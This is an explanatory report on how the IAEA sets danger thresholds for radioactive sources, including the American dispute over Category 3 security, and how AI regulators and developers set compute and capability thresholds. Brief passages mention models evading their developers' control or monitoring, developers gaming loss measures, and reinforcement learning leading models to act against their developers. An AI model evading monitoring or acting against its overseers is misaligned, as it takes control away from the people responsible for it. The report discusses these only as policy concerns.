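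Stricter control would also have drawbacks. The NRC says it considers whether a new security rule would make medical treatment less available or hinder the inspection of bridges and roads. It would impose a necessary measure regardless of cost, but would weigh the cost of any other. This policy does not settle the argument with GAO, because whether a measure is necessary depends on which harms count. Another participant at GAO's meeting said that thefts of Category 3 sources in the United States are rare, and that guarding them better might not be worth the expense.

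The strongest evidence of harm from replacing radioactive sources too quickly comes from hospitals. A National Academies committee found that some low- and middle-income countries had replaced the sources used in cancer therapy with other technology, and that patient care had suffered because hospitals lacked the trained staff and infrastructure to run it. The committee also found no viable or affordable substitute for some industrial uses in well logging and inspecting materials. Guarding a source is less disruptive than replacing it, and the committee recommended better security for existing sources in places that could not yet support the alternatives.

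The IAEA told the committee in June 2020 that it had no plan to re-evaluate its categories.

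## What do governments do with the categories?

The IAEA recommends that regulators take a source's category into account when they decide who needs a licence, how often to inspect and how well owners should guard the source. The categories can also guide emergency plans, warning labels and searches for orphan sources. They have no legal force of their own, and each government decides which duties start at which category.

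A small increase in a source's activity can give its owner many more duties if it crosses a category boundary. In the United States, a company with 0.9 TBq of caesium-137 has a Category 3 quantity and follows the general rules on radioactive material. A company with 1 TBq, which is 11% more and ten times the D-value, has a Category 2 quantity. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* lists the main extra duties: the company must check the background and fingerprints of anyone with unescorted access, run a documented security programme and plan a response with the local police.

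### The Code of Conduct

Most countries have accepted the IAEA's Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources, which covers Categories 1 to 3 and is not legally binding. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved it in September 2003, and the agency published it in 2004. By August 2025, 153 states had written to the IAEA's Director General to support the code, out of about 180 members, according to the agency's *Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources* page.

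Under the Code, each state should keep a national register that includes at least its Category 1 and 2 sources. In its 2005 guide, the IAEA suggests that regulators consider adding Category 3, because those sources can also cause severe injuries. It leaves the decision on Categories 4 and 5 to each country.

The Code is more detailed on trade. Before a Category 1 or 2 source leaves a country, the exporting state should notify the importing state and, where appropriate, get its consent. The exporting state should also make sure, as far as practicable, that the recipient is authorised to hold the source and that the importing country has the skills, resources and regulations to manage it. The importing state should apply similar tests before it agrees. A clause on exceptional circumstances covers shipments that cannot meet these conditions.

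The IAEA has added guidance, also voluntary, on imports and exports (last revised in 2011) and on disused sources (approved in 2017). States report their progress at IAEA meetings every three years, but the agency cannot punish a state that does nothing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that publishes an index of nuclear security, argued that countries should make the protection of sources a legal requirement (NTI, 2023). A binding treaty might have attracted fewer states. However, the figure of 153 counts letters of support, which a country can send without having a working register.

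### From guidance to law

The European Union uses the D-value as a legal threshold. *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013), which binds the member states, has a table of activities at which a source becomes a "high-activity sealed source". The table uses D-values for the common radionuclides, such as 0.1 TBq for caesium-137 and 0.03 TBq for cobalt-60. For radionuclides outside the table, the threshold is the D-value from the IAEA's 2006 publication.

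Before a national authority licenses one of these sources, it must check that the owner has arranged for the source to be managed safely after use. The owner must also provide money or an equivalent guarantee in case the business fails. These duties are meant to prevent the neglect that turns old equipment into orphan sources.

The previous directive, adopted in December 2003, set the threshold at a hundredth of A1, the transport value that the IAEA had just declined to use for its ranking. That gave 0.02 TBq for caesium-137 and 0.004 TBq for cobalt-60. The change to D-values raised the threshold by a factor of 5 for caesium-137 and 7.5 for cobalt-60. A 0.05 TBq caesium gauge stopped counting as a high-activity source under the new directive, although it was no safer than before.

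The United States chose a higher threshold for its extra security. The NRC's security rules, 10 CFR Part 37, apply to Category 1 and 2 quantities of 16 radioactive materials. The NRC had imposed similar duties by order after the attacks of September 2001, and its *Physical Protection of Byproduct Material* (2013) made them permanent, to give "reasonable assurance" against theft or diversion. The NRC shares regulation of sources with 40 "Agreement States", which license most users within their borders.

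The NRC also runs the National Source Tracking System, a register that records each Category 1 or 2 source from manufacture or import until its disposal, export or decay. Owners began reporting to it in January 2009. They must report a transfer by the end of the next working day and check their whole inventory against the register every January. By 2017, the system covered more than 77,000 sources held by about 1,400 licensees, according to the NRC's *Summary of Background Information that Informed the Category 3 Re-Evaluation and Analysis*.

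American law uses the calculated part of the IAEA's ranking and leaves out most of the adjustments. The IAEA put ytterbium-169 radiography sources in Category 2 because radiography has a poor accident record. *Radionuclides of Concern*, a guide from North Carolina's health department to the orders that preceded Part 37, lists the American Category 2 threshold for ytterbium-169 as 3 TBq, about 16 times the activity of a typical ytterbium source. An iridium-192 radiography source also drops out of the American Category 2 as it decays, whereas the IAEA keeps it there. A fixed number is easier for owners and inspectors to apply, but it doesn't reflect how often people lose a particular kind of device.

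Russia ranks sources separately for hazard and for security. SEC NRS's *Категоризация источников* ("Categorization of sources"), a page from a technical centre that supports the Russian regulator, describes federal rules from 2011 that require owners to put each source in one of five hazard categories, which follow the IAEA's. Russia also assigns sources to one of four groups for physical protection, depending on the work being done with them, so two sources in the same hazard category can need different security. Organisations that use only Category 4 and 5 sources register their activity instead of applying for a full licence.

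The table compares the points at which these controls normally begin.

| Control | Lowest A/D ratio | Caesium-137 (TBq) |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-activity sealed sources | 1 | 0.1 |
| Russian licence instead of registration | 1 | 0.1 |
| National register under the Code of Conduct | 10 | 1 |
| Export notification under the Code of Conduct | 10 | 1 |
| US security rules and source tracking | 10 | 1 |

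A gauge with a ratio of 5 is a high-activity source in Germany, but it is outside Part 37 in Texas. It is still regulated there, because the NRC and the states have basic rules on security, record-keeping and reporting losses for all licensed material.

### Small holdings that add up

Someone can hold several sources that are each below a threshold but together exceed it. The IAEA's summing rule covers this case by adding the A/D ratios of sources kept together. American regulators do the same, but divide each activity by the Category 2 threshold instead of the D-value. The stricter security rules apply once the total reaches 1.

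NCDHHS gives the example of a storeroom with 0.12 TBq of californium-252, 0.18 TBq of cobalt-60 and 0.3 TBq of plutonium-238. These amounts are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 of their thresholds. None of the sources would need the extra security on its own, but the fractions add up to 1.7, so the storeroom does.

Regulators also have to define when sources are "together". In the United States, sources count together if someone who broke through one barrier, such as a locked storeroom door, could reach them all. Sources in a safe inside the storeroom count separately while the safe is locked. This makes sense if the aim is to limit what a thief could take after one security failure, but it means an owner's duties depend partly on how the locks are arranged. GAO asked the NRC in 2014 to reconsider its definition. The NRC concluded in 2016 that its requirements were adequate, although better guidance might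 help.

The summing rule works only if someone knows about all the holdings. An inspector can add up the sources in a storeroom. But if a buyer orders from several sellers, no single seller sees the total, and a regulator sees it only if the sales are reported. A limit on each licence has the same weakness if one person can obtain several licences, or use one licence several times. The United States tracks individual Category 1 and 2 sources but not Category 3 ones, and its officials have argued over this for about twenty years.

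### The American dispute over Category 3

In the mid-2000s, while the NRC was designing its tracking system, its commissioners asked their staff about controls on weaker sources. The rule they approved in 2006 covered only Categories 1 and 2. In 2007, GAO investigators used an invented company to get a real licence and place orders that would have added up to a Category 3 quantity.

In April 2008, the NRC proposed tracking sources down to a tenth of the Category 3 threshold. Its staff argued that Category 3 sources were dangerous by the IAEA's own definition and that people could collect enough of them to reach a Category 2 quantity. The staff later narrowed the plan to Category 3 and above, but the commissioners split 2–2 and the rule failed, as the NRC announced in June 2009. In *Commissioner Lyons' Comments on SECY-09-0086*, Lyons (2009) wrote that he had first thought a wider system prudent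 but had become concerned about it. Some commissioners wanted a study of vulnerabilities first and objected that the plan had no basis in risk.

A group of federal agencies also concluded in 2009 that Category 2 was the right lower limit for physical protection. Its report is not public, so outsiders cannot fully check why the extra American security begins at ten times the D-value, though they can check how the IAEA calculated the D-value for caesium-137.

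GAO tested the licensing system again in 2015. In *Nuclear Security*, it reported that its investigators set up three fictitious companies and applied for a licence for each. Regulators stopped two, but a state official did not follow the screening procedures on the third. GAO obtained that licence and got sellers to agree to supply amounts that together made up a Category 2 quantity, though it never took possession of any material. It recommended that the NRC track Category 3 sources and make sellers check a buyer's licence with the regulator.

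The NRC's staff advised against both measures in their *Re-evaluation of Category 3 Source Security and Accountability* (2017). They listed the accumulation of Category 3 sources among four concerns, but judged that the evidence on threats, vulnerabilities and consequences did not justify the cost. The commissioners took more than four years to decide. In NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2021), they overruled the staff on licence checks and ordered a new rule, but agreed not to track Category 3 sources or add security requirements to prevent accumulation. A licence check would make forgery much harder but, without tracking, would not show how much Category 3 material a genuine licensee already had.

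While the staff were writing the rule, GAO ran another test. Its investigators used shell companies and forged licences to buy Category 3 quantities from two sellers, then refused the deliveries, and the material was returned. GAO concluded that someone could reach a Category 2 quantity by buying from more than one seller. The NRC reported that another attempted purchase had failed because the forgery was recognised.

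Three attempts are too few to show how often a forgery would succeed. But the 2022 result is a better argument for a new rule than the 2015 result. In 2015 an official had failed to follow existing procedures, so better training might have been enough. In 2022 the sellers were not required to check a Category 3 licence with the regulator, though they would have been for Category 1 or 2.

NRC staff sent the commissioners a draft, *Proposed Rule* (NRC, 2022), in December 2022. It would have required a seller of a Category 3 quantity to confirm the buyer's licence with the regulator, or through the NRC's online system, in the seven days before the transfer. The staff estimated a net cost of $23.1 million but had no figure for the security benefit, so they recommended the rule on qualitative grounds. NRC chair Christopher Hanson wrote to GAO that the staff had accelerated the work (NRC, 2023).

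NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2024) shows that Hanson and Commissioner Bradley Crowell approved the draft, while David Wright and Annie Caputo accepted minor updates but rejected the main provisions. In *Comments of Commissioner Caputo on SECY-22-0112*, Caputo objected that the rule would affect more than 4,000 licensees without any quantified benefit. She cited only one reported event involving a Category 3 source since 2017, and thought GAO had found isolated failures to apply the rules, not a fault in the rules themselves. In *Rulemaking Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet* (2024), Wright saw no evidence of "any threat, vulnerability, or consequence" that would justify the burden.

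In March 2024 the commissioners said they could not reach a decision, so they did not approve the draft. A Federal Register (2024) notice published on 2 April ended the work.

Wright's view that there was no vulnerability is hard to reconcile with GAO's two purchases. The objections about threat are stronger, because few incidents with Category 3 sources are on record, although a short record is weak evidence about the likelihood of a rare attack. On consequences, GAO counted economic losses, while the NRC told The Washington Times (2024) that it still looked mainly at early deaths and deterministic injuries.

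That choice largely decides whether the rule was worth its cost. Sandia estimated that a dirty bomb with a Category 3 amount would cause about $24 billion in economic losses. If those losses count, a rule costing $23.1 million would pay for itself by reducing the chance of one such attack by about 0.1 percentage points. The rule would have no benefit in that scenario if only early radiation deaths count, because Sandia's model predicted no such deaths.

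### What changed in 2026

By March 2026 the NRC had taken no further action on Category 3 licence checks, according to GAO. It had also postponed work on making licences harder to forge, which it now expects to finish in early 2027. In May 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its licensing rules to reduce the burden on users (NRC, 2026). The proposal's list of major provisions does not include a check on Category 3 licences.

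The NRC is also proposing to relax the rules for stronger sources, after an executive order by President Trump in May 2025 required a wholesale revision of its regulations. NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) would end the reinvestigation of staff every ten years and the weekly check that Category 2 material is still present. Owners would have to give refresher training and consult the local police at least every three years instead of every year, unless something important changed. They would no longer need a separate programme to maintain and test their security equipment.

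The NRC gives practical reasons for these changes. It reports that no reinvestigation has led an owner to withdraw someone's access since the checks began in 2013. It also argues that workers who use a radiography device every day would soon notice if the source were missing. This argument is weaker for a device in storage, where the owner would depend on the monitoring and alarms that the rules still require. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the date for the final version in its timeline of the NRC's new rules.

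None of these proposals changes the threshold quantities. A Category 2 source would have the same A/D ratio under the new rules and could cause the same injuries, but its owner would have fewer duties.

### Ranking and control

The IAEA separates the ranking from the controls. Its 2005 guide treats the category as one factor in licensing and inspection, and as a graded basis for choosing security measures, alongside other factors. The ratio alone cannot determine how many guards or inspections are enough, because that also depends on the likelihood of theft, the cost of protection and how much risk a government will accept.

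The D-value of caesium-137 has been 0.1 TBq since 2003, and nobody has recalculated the danger in that time. The EU has nevertheless raised its threshold for high-activity caesium sources from 0.02 to 0.1 TBq. The NRC proposed tracking caesium sources from 0.01 TBq in 2008, and its staff recommended 0.1 TBq in 2009, but the tracking threshold stayed at 1 TBq.

Keeping the ranking separate from the choice of controls lets countries share a ranking while they disagree about costs and threats, and a government can respond to a new threat without waiting for the IAEA to revise its numbers. But officials can also treat the ranking as if it settled which controls to impose. When the NRC's staff used the IAEA's definition of a dangerous source as the technical basis for tracking Category 3 sources, they had good evidence that such a source could injure someone, but they still needed to show that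 tracking would prevent enough harm to justify its cost.

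## What do AI thresholds rest on today?

AI developers also take on extra duties when their models cross certain thresholds. In the European Union, the duties begin when training a model takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and in California at 10^26. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their own thresholds, based on what a model can do. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed another kind, based on how well a model predicts text.

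The IAEA based the D-value on a named injury, a fixed exposure scenario, a published calculation and a quantity that an inspector can measure. The main AI thresholds can be judged on the same four points. Most have a named harm and a rough account of how AI could cause it, but none has a published calculation deriving the threshold from the harm.

### Training compute in law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. For an ordinary language model, a good estimate is

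operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training it took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, above the EU's threshold and below California's.

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but can try to rebut the presumption. In the Act's recitals, lawmakers describe compute as one approximation of capability and call 10^25 an initial threshold. When lawmakers agreed on the Act in December 2023, outside researchers estimated that only a few models, such as GPT-4,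 exceeded it.

The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This definition compares models with each other, so the best ones would qualify even if all of them were harmless. Its numerical threshold seems to reflect the leading models of 2023 more than any particular danger.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. President Biden had used the same number in an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Biden's order also set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Of these rules, that one was the closest to a D-value, which also depends on the material. Neither the order nor SB 53 shows how its numbers were derived.

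Lawmakers had practical reasons to choose compute. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Counting operations also takes much less work than testing for dangerous abilities. Compute can serve as a first filter for deciding which models to examine further without measuring harm precisely, as long as it rises and falls with harm closely enough that the dangerous models end up above the threshold.

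### How much harm counts

SB 53 is more exact about harm than about the reason for its compute threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
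- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, carried out by the model without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

OpenAI set a much higher threshold in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people would meet California's definition of a catastrophe but not OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

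Both definitions put people and money on the same scale, which the IAEA declined to do for radioactive sources. SB 53 treats $1 billion of damage like 50 casualties, or $20 million per casualty. If "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, OpenAI's figure is $100 million per casualty. Neither text explains its ratio. The D-value is also based on injury to one person, so a source can count as dangerous even if it could not cause a catastrophe as California defines it.

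The EU's definition of systemic risk covers significant effects on the EU market, including foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, that can spread at scale. A regulator could apply it to almost any serious harm, but could not calculate a threshold from it because it contains no figures.

SB 53 uses a compute threshold of 10^26 operations to set which models it covers, and a figure of 50 casualties to set which risks their developers must consider. Nobody has shown that a model just above 10^26 operations could contribute to an incident with 50 casualties, or that a model just below it could not. The law leaves that judgment to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, by requiring them to publish their own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

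### What the companies' thresholds measure

According to a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading developers, developers usually name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. They then test models for those capabilities. The companies often revise the details, so the date of each version matters.

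OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI also tracks cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. One test for Critical self-improvement is whether AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. This threshold is numerical, but it measures the speed of research, and OpenAI did not derive it from an amount of harm.

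Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. For chemical and biological weapons, the policy distinguishes between helping people with basic technical training make known weapons and helping more capable groups make new ones. Two other thresholds cover models that could commit sabotage with lasting consequences and models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

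Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to describing a calculation. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the first threshold for weapons if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. To apply this definition literally, the company would need to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed with and without the model, and how much damage they would do, but the threshold includes none of these figures.

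In practice, evaluators measure a step that comes before harm. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, novices attempt a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without, and evaluators measure how much access increases the success rate. This is good evidence about whether the model helps, and it is much closer to harm than a count of operations. But the developer still has to decide how large an increase counts as "meaningful" or "significant", and two careful evaluators could interpret the same result differently.

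Developers have sometimes activated safeguards before establishing that a model had reached the relevant threshold. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology on similar grounds. Both decisions were sensible given the uncertainty, but they mean that outsiders can't infer what a model can do from a company's announcement that it has activated safeguards.

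The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out a more systematic version of the same thing. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories to its safety chapter define risk tiers for each systemic risk, or other criteria where tiers would be unsuitable. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and they must include at least one that the model has not reached. Adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional. Developers choose where each tier begins, so two signatories can set different thresholds and both comply.

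The table compares these thresholds with the D-value.

| Threshold | Harm named | Route to the harm | What is measured | Calculation from harm to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-value (IAEA) | severe deterministic injury to one person | fixed exposure scenarios | activity | published in 2006 |
| EU AI Act | systemic risk, with no figures | broad effects of highly capable models | training compute, 10^25 operations | none |
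| SB 53 | more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | weapons, unsupervised attacks or crimes, loss of control | training compute, 10^26 operations | none |
| EU Code of Practice | systemic risk | weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | capabilities, in tiers the developer sets | not required |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars | biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | capabilities | none |
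| Anthropic (February 2026) | catastrophic damage | chemical and biological weapons, sabotage, automated research | capabilities | none |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | expected harm at severe scale | weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research | capabilities | none |
| OpenAI's perplexity proposal (November 2026) | loss of human control | models outgrow people's ability to monitor them | prediction of unseen text | none |

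### A limit on perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's own scores to start the process.

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Perplexity measures the result of the first stage. An evaluator gives the model text it has not seen and records the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Then

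loss = average of −ln p

perplexity = exp(loss)

A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. OpenAI reports the loss, which it also calls log-perplexity.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these scores mean that GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a typical probability of 37% and the model at 0.76 gave it 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, or a probability of about 50%.

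On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, as part of a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman call perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" that OpenAI has.

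They did not suggest a number for the first limit, or who would check that developers kept to it, but they proposed basing it on whether people can still monitor what the models do. That ties the limit to a harm, the loss of human control, but no one can tell from a model's score whether monitoring still works. Someone would have to test monitoring on models with different scores to find where it starts to fail.

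The same gap exists for other harms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. The IAEA could calculate the activity at which a source becomes dangerous because it had a model, however uncertain, of what a given dose does to bone marrow. OpenAI has a record of what its models could do at past scores, which is useful for forecasting. It has no comparable account of what harm a model scoring 0.70 could do.

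Comparing scores between companies is also difficult. OpenAI tested its models on a set of internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), and a rival could not repeat the test without access to that code. Mowshowitz adds that scores depend on how a developer splits text into tokens and what data it trains on, but he still considers the measure useful for following one company's progress over time. That may be enough for a first agreement, because each developer could track its own models, but a limit shared by all developers would require them to use the same test.

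### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

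The first is that loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

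The second drawback is that developers could game the measure. Kaplan argues that a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, and that this would cost almost nothing. The owner of a caesium source cannot do the same, because every becquerel gives off the same radiation however the owner measures it.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and reports evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

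OpenAI's own data support the first objection. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being nearly three years apart, so almost all of OpenAI's progress in that time came after pretraining. Someone who tracked only the loss would have noticed very little between 2023 and late 2025. But by Kaplan's own account, Pachocki proposed limits based on loss and other measurements, so the two men disagree mainly about how much the loss should count.

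Kaplan would add three measures: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is the closest of these to a harm, because people may not be able to stop a model they cannot monitor. The overall capability score has the same weakness as perplexity, since a rise from 137 to 149 shows that a model is more capable but not how many more people it could hurt.

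Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that we should track how much AI contributes to building new models, and whether monitoring is improving, at least as closely as we track the usual measures of performance.

### More capability from the same compute

Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reported. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. SB 53 therefore does not count most of these models as frontier models, even though some advanced the frontier.

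Willison (2025) posted a statement in March that Anthropic did not consider Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 10^26 FLOP model, but that future models would be much bigger. Models then became far more capable, yet most of those released in 2026 still did not reach 10^26 FLOP, which few people had expected.

This is because developers have learned to get more from each operation. The 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations in October 2023, when Biden signed his order, would need about 4 × 10^24 three years later, less than half the EU's threshold. The estimated halving time ranges from 5 to 14 months, which would put the later figure between about 7 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^25, still well below California's threshold.

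Progress may have sped up since then. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the research group's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over a two-year period as over the previous two years. The acceleration began in April 2024 and roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The extra operations these models use to answer a question don't count towards either legal threshold, because both cover only training.

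A radioactive source also changes over time, but regulators can predict how. Each remaining becquerel is as harmful as before, so a D-value means the same in 2026 as it did in 2003. The meaning of a compute threshold isn't fixed in this way, because the danger from a model trained with 10^26 operations depends on what its developer knew about training at the time.

Compute remains relevant despite Kaplan's disclosure. He wrote that most of the models were below 10^26 operations, so the strongest could be above it. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that newer methods could produce an equally strong model with 10^26. He also argued that the effect on international agreements depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. If these abilities still require very large amounts, governments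 could detect attempts to develop them by monitoring data centres, but a project that needed less would be easier to hide.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called that number a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has proposed 10^25 instead. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, since the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

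David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects to the lower threshold of 10^25 operations, which was in an Anthropic-drafted bill circulating in Congress by October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he puts the leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold, and expects the costs to fall on smaller developers.

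Sacks and McCandlish could both be right. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will be able to afford to train a model with 10^25 operations, including some whose models are far behind the best. As training gets more efficient, dangerous abilities will also appear in models trained with less computing. A fixed threshold will therefore cover more models that don't need the extra rules and miss more that do. A revenue condition like the one in SB 53 would exempt small companies, including any with a dangerous model.

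If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, lowering the threshold tenfold makes up for only about 27 months of progress. Developers also usually keep their training compute secret, and McCandlish says outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's. An inspector can measure the activity of a caesium source with an instrument, but has to rely on the developer's records to find out whether a model was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

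The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure without new legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. If new evidence showed that bone marrow fails at a lower dose, the IAEA could put that dose into its published formulas and get a new D-value. EU and California officials have no such formula, so they will have to judge each time which models are capable enough to need the extra rules.

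## Could an AI threshold be calculated from modelled harm?

Several groups of researchers have tried to estimate how much harm an AI model could add, given what it can do. They have put figures on extra losses from cybercrime and on the extra risk of an epidemic. None of the main attempts yet includes the IAEA's final step of specifying a harm and calculating the threshold from it.

### From accepted risk to tested ability

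*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how to derive a capability threshold from a limit on risk. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk to accept. It might require that a model not raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. It would then work out how a model's capabilities could lead to that damage, and set the capability threshold at the level where the risk would exceed the limit. Evaluators can test for a capability more easily than they can estimate a risk, so developers would still rely mainly on the capability threshold.

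Koessler and colleagues wanted risk estimates to inform these thresholds but not to determine them, because the estimates were still unreliable. They also pointed out that a company has an incentive to underestimate the risk. A regulator could limit this by checking the estimates, or by having different assessors estimate different steps of an attack.

Even with a perfect risk estimate, someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept. In one survey, the accepted yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The IAEA avoided most of this problem by asking only whether a source could severely injure one person.

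Two reviews from 2026 suggest that practice has changed little. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* says that capability thresholds often leave out external factors, such as who is likely to attack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* adds that the thresholds lack the numbers needed to enforce them consistently.

### What a test score means for cybercrime

Calculating a threshold requires knowing how a model's test score affects the success of real attacks. There is no good data on this, so researchers have asked experts to estimate it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, notes that the nuclear power industry also relies on expert estimates.

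SaferAI first tried the idea on one step of an imagined attack. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI. They showed the experts five puzzles of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a computer security test. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if it had an AI model that could solve puzzles up to that level. The estimates were 30–35% for the models then available, and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

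Only seven experts answered every question, and the team discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood the task. The experts worked in two groups. One thought that a model able to solve hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought the model would add little, because real malware development was much messier than a puzzle. Trials comparing how people perform with and without AI might settle this disagreement, but more puzzles would not.

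The next study covered whole attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, they estimated

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They calculated the loss without AI, with the best AI of late 2025, and with a model that could solve every task in two security tests.

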